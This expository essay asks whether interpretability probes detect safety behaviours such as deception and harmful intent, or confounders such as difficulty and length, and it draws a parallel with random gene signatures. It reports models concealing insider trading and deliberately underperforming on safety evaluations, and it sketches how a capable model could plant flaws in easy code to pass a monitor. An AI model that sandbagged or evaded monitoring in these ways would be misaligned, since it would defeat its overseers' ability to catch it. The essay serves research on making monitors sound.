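# Do interpretability probes predict safety, or capability, difficulty and length?

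## Probes, feature sets and shared factors

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. Researchers have applied probes to language models for about a decade, at first to learn whether the models encoded grammar. More recently they have tried to detect behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception or sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer). A probe takes little compute to run, and it does not depend on what the model writes about its own reasoning, which may not match what the model computed.

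However, a probe's success in a test can be misleading. Its output may depend on a broad property of the situation, such as the difficulty of the question or the length of the answer, that happens to accompany the behaviour. For example, a probe that does well on a deception test may still miss deceptive answers to easy questions or flag honest answers to hard ones. Finding out whether a particular probe has this defect requires data and some basic statistics.

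### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's activation. The length of this list depends on the model. In Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes, it is 1,024 numbers for the model with 410 million parameters and 2,048 for the one with 1.4 billion. A single number in the list seldom has a meaning that a person could name.

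A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Since w has as many entries as h, it is a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. For the larger Pythia model, the whole probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers. A probe this simple can work only if the model encodes the property in a simple way. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) cites substantial earlier work indicating that models may represent some high-level properties, such as truthfulness and political perspective, along directions of this kind.

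A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels on the activations of the model being studied. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, which encourages features that each stand for something fairly specific. A researcher reads the passages on which a feature is active and names it, for example "apology" or "legal language".

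To predict a behaviour from SAE features, a researcher selects the features whose activity correlates with the behaviour in a labelled sample and combines them into one score. Such a set is called a signature, a term from genetics, where the set consists of genes. A signature resembles a probe in which most of the weights are zero, with the labels used to select the features. Because its features have names, a signature can look better understood than an ordinary probe, but a feature with a plausible name may still be in the set because it tracks difficulty or length.

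### How researchers train and test a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their deception probe illustrates the usual steps. They wrote two conversations around each of 306 true statements. The conversations differ only in the system prompt, the instruction before the user's first message, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant gives the same reply, which begins to state the true fact but stops five words before the end, so the sentence could still turn out true or false. They recorded activations over the reply alone, because the system prompt contains the label and a probe with access to it could succeed just by detecting a word.

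Bajwa and Poesio fitted the weights in two ways. Logistic regression searches for the boundary that best separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones and uses the result as the direction. Because a reply has many tokens, they also needed a way to get one score for the whole reply. They compared using the last token, an average over tokens and a weighting that the probe learns. They chose the layer where probes performed best on parts of the training data held out from fitting.

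Bajwa and Poesio held out a fifth of the examples for testing. Success on these examples shows that the probe has not simply memorised its training data. However, the training and test examples were produced in the same way, so any regularity in that process that accompanies the label will help the probe on both. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on data from other sources, known as out-of-distribution data. For deception, they used 54 examples from one collection of scenarios and 742 from another, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

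The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three deceptive replies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies 0.5 and 0.1. It scores the deceptive reply higher in five of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, failing only on 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

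The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold for counting a reply as deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because no single threshold would suit both of their fitting methods. But any property that places deceptive replies above honest ones raises the AUROC, even if it has nothing to do with deception.

### Confounders and generic factors

In epidemiology, a confounder is, in simple terms, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome (Ikram, 2019, *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*). For a probe, the score takes the place of the exposure, and the behaviour it predicts is the outcome. Suppose a variable G raises both the probe score P and the behaviour B, and nothing else connects P and B. P and B will then rise and fall together, so an observer who sees only those two can predict one from the other.

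Suppose a model invents answers more often when questions are hard, and the probe has learned to detect difficulty from the model's activations. The probe will then flag invented answers at a rate better than chance, but it will be just as likely to flag a correct answer to an equally hard question.

Under an older definition, a confounder is any variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject this definition because controlling for some such variables introduces bias. They propose instead that a confounder is a member of some smallest set of variables that suffices to remove the confounding, and they admit only variables that precede the exposure or at least do not result from it. This restriction matters for probes, especially for length. If a deceptive answer runs long because a false story needs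 supporting detail, its length is a consequence of the deception, and a researcher who removes everything associated with length will also remove part of the signal the probe should detect.

A generic factor is a broad property that affects many measurements at once. Capability, difficulty, confidence and length often come up in work on safety probes. They vary at different levels, and the level at which a factor varies determines which comparisons it can distort.

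| Generic factor | Varies between | Typical measure | Constant when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | models | a capability score: one number per model that summarises its results on many general benchmarks | all data come from one model |
| Difficulty | questions | share of attempts, or of test-takers, that get the question right | all attempts answer the same question |
| Confidence | tokens or attempts | highest probability that the model gives to any next token | the compared tokens or attempts have equal confidence |
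| Length | responses | number of tokens | the compared responses are equally long |

Capability is the same for all of a model's answers, so it cannot explain why a probe separates the honest ones from the deceptive ones. It can explain why, across twenty models, those with a higher value on some internal measure also behave more safely. Difficulty, by contrast, confounds most studies of a single model, because they usually pool answers to many questions. There is good evidence that activations encode difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on activations from before the first word of the answer predicted both how hard a question is for people and how often the model would succeed. The probes outperformed baselines that used only word counts or length. The two kinds of difficulty are distinct, and they diverged further as the model under study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS,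 reasoned at greater length.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how closely a linear probe on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, tracked the model's error in predicting each token. The correlation was 0.549. It fell to 0.283 when Carmichael controlled for the highest next-token probability, and to 0.282 with a further control for the overall size of the activation. About half of the correlation therefore disappeared after controlling for the model's confidence, which can be read from the output without a probe. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small network that predicts whether a classifier will label an example correctly. The classifier put more probability on its top choice for the examples that this network marked as likely successes.

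The effect of response length on a probe score depends on how the researcher combines tokens. If a response gets the score of its highest-scoring token, a long response has more chances to score high, whatever its content. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but the average still reflects any steady difference between the activations of early and late tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher measures P, G and B on the same set of responses and rescales each to an average of zero and a variance of one. P correlates 0.8 with G, and B correlates 0.7 with G. The relations are then

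P = 0.8 G + e

B = 0.7 G + u

where e and u stand for everything else that moves the probe score and the behaviour. If no other link exists, e and u have no correlation with G or with each other. To find the correlation between P and B, multiply the two expressions and take the average. All terms vanish except 0.8 × 0.7 × G², and the average of G² is one. The correlation is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

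A correlation of 0.56 would pass as a respectable result for a probe. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution and the researcher counts the upper half of B as positive cases, a correlation r corresponds to an AUROC of 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2). For r = 0.56 this is about 0.76, so the probe would correctly rank roughly three out of four pairs of a positive and a negative case, even though it is connected to the behaviour only through G.

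Partial correlation is the standard way to look for a further connection. It is the correlation that remains between two variables once the researcher has regressed a third out of both. SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics package, describes the calculation in terms of errors: predict P from G and keep the errors, do the same for B, and correlate the two sets of errors. With one control variable the result equals

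r(P,B | G) = [r(P,B) − r(P,G) · r(B,G)] / √([1 − r(P,G)²] · [1 − r(B,G)²])

In the example, the numerator is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.51), about 0.43, so the partial correlation is zero, as expected. If the researcher had observed a correlation of 0.70 between P and B, the numerator would have been 0.14 and the partial correlation about 0.33, which would suggest some link beyond G.

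Real data can match the constructed case almost exactly. *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* (Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2012) describes a visual search study by Lleras and colleagues, who tested children of several ages and a group of adults. Across 40 observations, the time people took to find a target correlated 0.51 with the share of very fast responses they gave after an interruption. Age correlated −0.78 with search time and −0.66 with the share of very fast responses. The product of these two correlations is also 0.51, so controlling for age left a partial correlation of −0.01 between search time and fast responses.

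Wetzels and Wagenmakers warn that failing to find a correlation is not evidence that none exists, since noisy data would produce the same failure. The formula removes only the linear part of G's influence, and if the measure of G is unreliable, some of that influence remains, a problem that Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) examine in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. We also can't tell from a correlation of zero which way the causes run. For example, the internal state behind P might lower the model's confidence, and low confidence might lead the model to invent an answer. Controlling for confidence would then also bring the correlation to zero, even though the probe had found an early step in the process that produces the behaviour.

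### What a good score may support

Researchers who report a high AUROC may mean any of three things: that the probe predicts the behaviour, that it detects this behaviour and not something broader, or that the model uses what the probe detects when producing the behaviour. Each claim requires different evidence.

If a probe is used only for prediction, testing it on suitable held-out data is enough, and it can rely on a generic factor such as difficulty as long as that factor remains linked to the behaviour. For example, a monitor that detects invented answers by tracking question difficulty will still catch some of them. But if conditions change, such as when a new group of users asks mostly hard questions and gets sound answers, it may flag those answers by mistake.

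Showing that a probe detects one particular behaviour requires testing it on data where that behaviour varies separately from the features that usually accompany it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimated language learners' proficiency from their writing. The results suggested that the probes tended to rely on a text's language and topic, which were correlated with proficiency scores in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio guarded against one such shortcut in their sycophancy data. In 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that had learned to detect agreement in general would score these examples wrongly.

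Researchers took some time to distinguish whether a model uses information from whether a probe can find it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the early literature, in which researchers probed language systems for properties such as parts of speech, tense and sentence structure. Some of them took a successful linear probe as a sign that the system relied on the property. Belinkov argues that the training procedure does not support this inference. Researchers first train the model on one task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, then freeze it and train the probe on another, such as naming parts of speech. Because the model's original task plays no part in training the probe, the probe's accuracy is evidence about the activations but cannot show whether parts of speech contribute to the judgement of the review.

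Belinkov's survey describes experiments that test whether models use the properties probes find, with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. This improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, deleted the directions the probes found, and repeated the process. Some properties that probes could read very well mattered little for the model's predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, and found that a probe could still learn to predict the property. Whether a model uses a property therefore has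 to be shown case by case, by intervening on the activations. Belinkov also discusses controls for the probe itself, including control tasks with random labels, which measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

Safety probes show the same gap between detecting a behaviour and changing it. Bajwa and Poesio added their directions back into the model's activations, a technique called steering, to see whether the behaviour would change. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression worked better for detection and difference of means worked better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy. A high AUROC is therefore a poor guide to which direction will change the model's behaviour.

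Successful steering does not prove that a probe measures one specific behaviour, because the model may well use a generic factor to produce that behaviour. For example, if a model's internal estimate of difficulty helps determine whether it guesses or declines to answer, steering along that estimate will change how often it guesses, even though the direction represents difficulty.

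## Three views of what a predictive probe shows

Researchers who agree that a probe predicts unsafe behaviour may disagree about why. On the property view, the probe detects something the model represents about safety, such as that a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive. On the generic-factor view, much of the score may come from difficulty, confidence or familiar wording, and a control is needed to find out how much. On the practical view, what the probe detects matters little as long as it predicts well where people use it.

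### The property view

In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), Han, Qian and colleagues present SafeSwitch, a system that predicts whether a chat model is about to give a harmful answer and, if so, pushes it towards a refusal. They plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions for safe requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The three groups overlapped in early layers but separated in later ones, where the boundary between safe and harmful requests was almost perpendicular to the boundary between refusal and compliance. They conclude that language models "inherently encode their recognition of unsafe instructions and their intent to respond".

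SafeSwitch therefore uses two small networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. The system multiplies them:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the product of the two probabilities exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on extra weights in the model's output layer that favour an explained refusal. A request with a 0.9 probability of being harmful and a 0.4 probability of compliance gives 0.36, so the system leaves the model to refuse on its own.

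Han and colleagues report results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flags). Probes on the last few layers reached an F1 above 85 per cent before the model had written anything. After three tokens of the answer, the two-stage version exceeded 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 87 per cent for the three other models. SafeSwitch reduced Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark from 58.1 to 6.6 per cent. Llama's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, but its score for answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 73.5 to 62.5.

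These results are good evidence that the probe is predictive, but weaker evidence that it detects harmfulness itself. F1 has no fixed chance level. A system that flags everything scores 67 per cent when half of the cases are positive. When Han and colleagues tested SafeSwitch on unfamiliar requests, they restricted the training data for the refusal weights but not for the probe, so the test provides little evidence of how well the probe generalises. They also found that the probe sometimes flagged innocent questions about historical events or violent films, and ordinary requests with sensitive wording.

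Tests in settings unlike the training data make a better case. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on responses in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones. Simple role-play and a concealed trade have little subject matter in common, so a probe that had only learned the topics of its training data should have failed. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence. Apollo Research, which published the work, wants tests in which the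 transcript does not make the deception obvious.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that such probes detect intent. The choice of system prompt used to contrast honesty with deception explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5 per cent. According to the paper, a probe that has learned to detect overt lies should therefore recognise them whether they concern the size of whales or historical dates. These results don't establish that the probes detect intent, because a different system prompt can also change how the model writes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) extends this line of work to sabotage, and its probes worked best on the larger models.

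### The generic-factor view

Critics usually accept the published scores but argue that a generic factor, such as capability, difficulty or length, could have produced them. They argue that anyone who claims a probe predicts safety should rule this out.

Bulut (2026) argues for the difficulty view in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Several studies report that probes can predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed, sometimes from the first four tokens. But these studies compare attempts at different problems, and "a probe can score well by reading which problem it is". If the data contain one attempt per problem, the AUROC compares only attempts at different problems, so it cannot measure whether the probe would tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. Bulut would therefore treat scores pooled across problems as measurements of difficulty until a question-only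 baseline or a within-question evaluation shows otherwise. Bulut does not claim that activations contain no information about the attempt, only that pooled scores cannot establish that they do.

Carmichael applies the same reasoning to the model's confidence. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60 per cent of the raw probe signal on average. "Raw correlations are easy to produce," Carmichael writes, and the test is whether they remain after the control. Some did, but how much signal remained varied greatly between models, so passing this test on one model does not justify the same claim about another.

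The argument that probes detect wording starts from their failures on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that probe accuracy collapsed on an unfamiliar dataset. They reason that this should not happen if activations encode a stable notion of harmfulness and the probe has found it. They also found that a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases performed about as well as the probes on familiar data, and they conclude that the probes learned trigger words and typical ways of phrasing an instruction. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar collapse after highly predictive words were removed. *Position* (2026), a critique of evidence in misalignment research, reports that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often fired on harmless sarcasm and on recited lines.

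A probe and a word counter can get equal scores while using different information to rank the same examples correctly. Equal scores do show that the dataset was too easy to reveal a difference between the two methods. Defending the property view then requires a harder dataset, because a higher score on the old one won't help.

### The practical view

A company deciding which model should answer a question, or which conversations a person should review, needs a prediction but may not need a theory of what the model represents.

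Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built a system of the first kind, known as a router. Their pool contained two models with 7 billion parameters and the larger GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each of the five they trained a linear probe that estimates, from activations at the end of the prompt, the probability that the model will answer correctly. The router then calculates

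utility = p − λc

where p is the estimated probability of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of cost. It sends the question to the model with the highest utility. Suppose λ is 0.2, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1. On an easy question with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, the utilities are 0.88 and 0.75, so the small model answers. On a hard question with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90, they are 0.28 and 0.70, and the large model answers.

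On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the router matched the strongest model's 92 per cent accuracy at about 70 per cent lower cost. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the best accuracy of 93.3 per cent at 37 per cent lower cost. On easier school problems it chose a small mathematics model, which scored 94.5 per cent for $0.34, compared with 94.4 per cent for $2.40 from GPT-OSS at high effort.

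Lugoloobi and colleagues say that the activations encode how difficult a question is for the particular model being probed. Routing needs exactly this information, and Bulut agrees that a router can legitimately use it. However, a probe is only worth running if it outperforms predictors that need less compute, which it usually did. For one mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier based on weighted word counts and 0.61 for question length. But for a general model of the same size, question length alone reached 0.73 and the linear probe only 0.68.

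Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a practical view while testing sparse autoencoders. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also made some harmful texts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and changes of task that were absent from the training data.

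The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe limited to a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to generalize better than the linear probe, because they thought a small set of meaningful features would be less likely to include accidental correlations. The result counts against the idea that a signature is safer than an ordinary probe because a person can read the names of its features.

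They do not claim that the linear probe found a concept of harmful intent. They suggest that the model may have no such concept and that the probe may combine many others. They distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise helps it predict only on the training examples, spurious correlations help on any data of the same kind, and true signal still helps on data of a different kind. Because this definition of true signal refers only to prediction, a generic factor would qualify if it stayed linked to harmful requests in the new data.

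Smith and colleagues still needed some idea of what their probes were detecting. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for separating the two collections responded to question marks, because the harmless collection contained questions and every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before obtaining the scores above, and they presume that the linear probe would otherwise have learned them too. A monitor trained on the original data might have let a harmful request through because it was phrased as a question.

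### When the factor and the behaviour separate

The main objection to the practical view is that a monitor relying on a generic factor, such as task difficulty, can miss harm as well as raise false alarms once that factor stops accompanying the behaviour. For example, a monitor for a coding assistant might flag work on tasks the model is likely to fail. As long as dangerous code comes from honest mistakes, most of it will come from hard tasks, and the monitor will catch a good share. But if a more capable model deliberately inserts a flaw into an easy program, the probe will correctly detect an easy task and the monitor will pass the code. The monitor's past accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because low ability and bad outcomes went together in the earlier data.

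The results of Lugoloobi and colleagues show a mild form of this separation. As GPT-OSS reasoned at greater length, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the AUROC of the probe that predicted its success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On a separate set of competition problems, probes still predicted how hard people find a question almost as well as before. A monitor based on human difficulty would therefore have kept issuing much the same warnings, even though the model could now answer many of those questions. Some information about success remained, since a small nonlinear network still reached an AUROC of 0.76.

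A probe can also fail because it detects the wrong safety property. A lie detector, for example, would miss a model that does harm without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes probes that detected one model, the "Liar", in 96 to 100 per cent of cases but missed another, the "Fanatic".

Supporters of the practical view can answer that users should retest a probe whenever conditions change, as the Google DeepMind team did with new jailbreaks. Retesting works for changes that people can anticipate and label. But for deliberate sabotage by a model more capable than any tested before, there may be no relevant examples to test on until the monitor has missed some. Evidence about what the probe detects is then the best available guide to whether it will work.

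### Where the views predict different results

Five questions separate the views in ways that experiments can address.

| Question | Property view | Generic-factor view | Practical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected or random features? | Selected features predict much better than random sets of equal size | Random sets do nearly as well, because many features carry the factor | Either will do if it predicts on new data |
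| Attempt or question? | The probe ranks attempts at the same question better than chance | Within a question, the AUROC falls to about 0.5 | Question difficulty is enough for routing, but not for choosing between answers |
| Activations or visible output? | The probe adds accuracy to confidence, length and text | It adds little or nothing | The probe is worth running if it adds accuracy or costs less |
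| Behaviour or wording? | Scores follow the behaviour when the wording changes | Scores follow the wording | Wording is enough while users write like the training data |
| Safety or capability? | An internal measure predicts safety among equally capable models | The association disappears at equal capability | The measure is useful until a capable model misbehaves |

A probe can support the property view on one question and the generic-factor view on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful prompts beat a text classifier in every comparison on a dataset where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, so they used something the classifier could not get from the words. But on a second dataset, the same probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. *Pressure-Testing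 Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its deception probes hardly depended on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, since removing its influence lowered the AUROC by less than 0.004. Yet probes trained on a narrow set of contrasting examples appeared to rely on hedging and shorter responses, while more varied training data produced probes that generalised beyond such cues.

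## Random gene signatures that predict breast cancer outcome

Comparing selected features with random ones has a precedent in cancer research. In the 2000s, many research groups published sets of genes whose activity in a tumour predicted how long the patient would live. They often concluded that the biological process behind the genes helped drive the disease. In 2011, three researchers in Brussels showed that most large sets of genes picked at random also predicted survival.

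### How a gene signature divides patients

A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA, usually to make a protein. A microarray measures the RNA from thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once, giving one number per gene for each tumour. A gene expression signature is a set of genes whose combined expression researchers use as a marker of a state or process, such as a lack of oxygen or a resemblance to stem cells.

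*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) describes how researchers commonly used gene signatures to argue that a biological mechanism mattered in human cancer. They studied the mechanism in mice or cultured cells, found genes whose expression changed with it, and showed that the expression of these genes correlated with survival in patients.

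Venet and colleagues examined that inference using data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom had died. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of its genes' expression, which is the weighted sum of their expression levels that varies most from patient to patient. They then split the patients into two groups at the median of this sum. The split does not use survival data.

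They then compared survival in the two groups using the hazard ratio. A group's hazard is the rate at which its surviving patients die at a given time, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. If each group has 100 living patients at the start of a year, and 10 die in one group and 5 in the other, the ratio for that year is about 2. Cox regression, the usual method, estimates a single ratio for the whole period and can include patients who were still alive when the study ended.

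The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups really had the same survival. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A signature that split patients in a way unrelated to survival would still give a significant result 5 per cent of the time.

### Laughter, social defeat and skin cells

Venet and colleagues began with three signatures that had no plausible connection to cancer. One came from a study of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells. Another came from the brains of mice that had lost confrontations with other mice. The third distinguished skin fibroblasts, a type of connective tissue cell, by their location on the body. All three divided breast cancer patients into groups with significantly different survival.

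Three examples could be a coincidence, so they tested 1,890 signatures from a public collection covering all fields of biomedicine. Of these, 67 per cent were significant at 0.05 and 23 per cent had a p-value below 0.00001. Much biomedical research concerns cancer, so the collection might have favoured cancer genes. To rule this out, they replaced each signature with the same number of genes drawn at random from the genome. Of the random sets, 77 per cent were significant at 0.05 and 30 per cent had a p-value below 0.00001, slightly more than the original signatures.

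Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 42 predicted survival at the usual significance threshold, but only 18 did better than at least 95 per cent of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. The abstract counts 28 signatures as not significantly better than random, one fewer than the 29 these figures imply, but either number is more than half.

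Eighteen of the 47 published signatures passed, whereas only two or three would have if they had been no better than random sets. As a group, the published signatures therefore predicted survival better than random genes. This is unsurprising, because researchers had selected the genes in some of them for their correlation with patient outcome. But one could not tell from a significant p-value which signatures had this advantage.

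Larger sets were more likely to be significant. A single gene had a 26 per cent chance of reaching the 0.05 threshold. Over 90 per cent of random sets with more than 100 genes reached it, as did all 1,000 random sets at the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes.

### Proliferation and the meta-PCNA index

Tumours grow because their cells divide, or proliferate, and doctors had for decades used the rate of proliferation to predict breast cancer outcome. A dividing cell expresses thousands of genes that a resting cell does not, so proliferation affects a large part of any expression profile. In *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues (2008) combined data on 2,833 tumours and found that nine published signatures with little overlap in their genes predicted outcome about equally well. When they kept only the proliferation genes in each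 signature, overall performance did not fall, and it improved for some. The other genes typically predicted less well.

To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues started with PCNA, a protein that helps regulate DNA copying and that pathologists commonly use to estimate how many cells in a tissue are dividing. Using expression data from 36 healthy human tissues, Venet and colleagues ranked 13,077 genes by how closely their expression followed that of the PCNA gene. They called the top 1 per cent, 131 genes, the meta-PCNA signature. A tumour's meta-PCNA index is the median expression of these genes. Because Venet and colleagues selected the genes in healthy tissue, they could not have tuned the index to the survival of cancer patients.

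They then regressed the index out of each gene's expression in the cancer data, as in a partial correlation. After the adjustment, the published and random signatures lost almost all of their association with survival, although a few published ones still predicted it strongly.

An adjustment can also weaken an association by damaging the data. To check for this, Venet and colleagues shuffled the index values among patients and repeated the adjustment. The signatures then predicted survival as well as before adjustment, so the original loss came from removing proliferation. A signature's hazard ratio also depended closely on how strongly its first principal component correlated with the index, with an R² of 0.9 across the published signatures.

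A simple model shows why large random sets work so well. Suppose that each gene in a set correlates with proliferation by the same amount, a, and that the genes have no other connection with each other. After rescaling every gene to the same variance, the average of k genes correlates with proliferation by

r = a√k / √(1 + (k − 1)a²)

For a = 0.2, this gives 0.20 for one gene, 0.54 for ten and 0.90 for a hundred. The part of each gene's expression unrelated to proliferation averages out, while the shared part remains. Real genes vary in how strongly their expression is related to proliferation, and in some it falls as proliferation rises. The first principal component can give those genes a negative weight, so they don't have to cancel the others.

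The model also shows why deleting known proliferation genes from a signature, as several researchers had tried, doesn't solve the problem. Venet and colleagues found that 58 per cent of all genes on the microarray correlated significantly with meta-PCNA in these patients. When they deleted every gene with a known role in cell division from a stem cell signature, the remaining genes still correlated far more strongly with meta-PCNA than genes in general did.

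This finding weakens an argument by Park, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks*. They identified 147 gene pairs that predicted breast cancer survival. Because only one pair contained a meta-PCNA gene, they concluded that the pairs were not associated with proliferation. However, a gene outside meta-PCNA can still follow proliferation. They may be right, since their method uses changes in the correlation between two genes and not the expression of each gene, but they would need to adjust for the meta-PCNA index to show it.

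Venet and colleagues stress that they did not show that proliferation drives breast cancer. Adjusting for proliferation also does not prove that a mechanism is irrelevant, since the adjustment would hide any mechanism that harms patients by making tumour cells divide faster. They also say that their results have no bearing on whether a signature is useful in the clinic, since a test can predict relapse accurately without explaining it.

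### Comparing a signature with random ones

Cox regression tests the null hypothesis that two groups of patients have the same survival, and Venet and colleagues call the resulting p-value the nominal p-value. In breast cancer, that hypothesis is usually false even when random genes define the groups, so rejecting it provides hardly any evidence for a researcher's proposed mechanism. Adding more patients doesn't help, because a larger sample lowers the nominal p-value for any real association, including one that most genes share.

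The relevant null hypothesis is that the signature predicts survival no better than a random set of genes of the same size. A researcher can test it by drawing many random sets, putting each through the same procedure on the same patients, and calculating an empirical p-value:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets drawn)

Suppose a signature has a hazard ratio of 2.4 and a nominal p-value of 0.001. A researcher draws 99 random gene sets of the same size, and 11 of them have a hazard ratio of 2.4 or more. The empirical p-value is (1 + 11) / (1 + 99) = 0.12, so the signature is not significantly better than random. If only 3 random sets had reached 2.4, the p-value would have been 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the signature itself as one of the sets. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws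 could justify. With 1,000 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The random sets must be the same size as the signature because larger sets predict better. A 100-gene signature would look good compared with random sets of five genes even if it measured only proliferation.

Beck, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) built this comparison into a method called *Significance Analysis of Prognostic Signatures*. They applied it to 5,320 gene sets in pooled data from 2,731 breast cancer patients. By the nominal test, 28 per cent of the sets predicted outcome, but only 14 per cent did significantly better than random sets.

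A signature can outperform nearly all random gene sets and still be a poor predictor if the random sets predict very little. In one slow-growing type of breast cancer, Beck and colleagues found that 18 per cent of gene sets beat the random ones but only 9 per cent passed the nominal test. They therefore required a gene set to pass both tests and to contain an unusual number of genes that predict outcome individually. Across all breast cancers, 11 per cent of the sets met all three requirements.

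*Severe testing with high-dimensional omics data for enhancing biomedical scientific discovery* (2022) describes a search for substitutes for 48 published signatures. The substitutes could not include proliferation genes, genes from the original signature or genes involved in the same biological processes. Every signature still had many substitutes that predicted survival equally well, on the order of 10¹⁴³ gene sets under strict assumptions. The paper concludes that none of the 48 had a sensible biological interpretation. But there are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 genes from 10,000, so even 10¹⁴³ matching sets could be a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The search therefore shows that a signature's genes can be replaced, but not how often a random replacement would predict as well, which is what the empirical p-value measures.

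### Shuffling patients instead of genes

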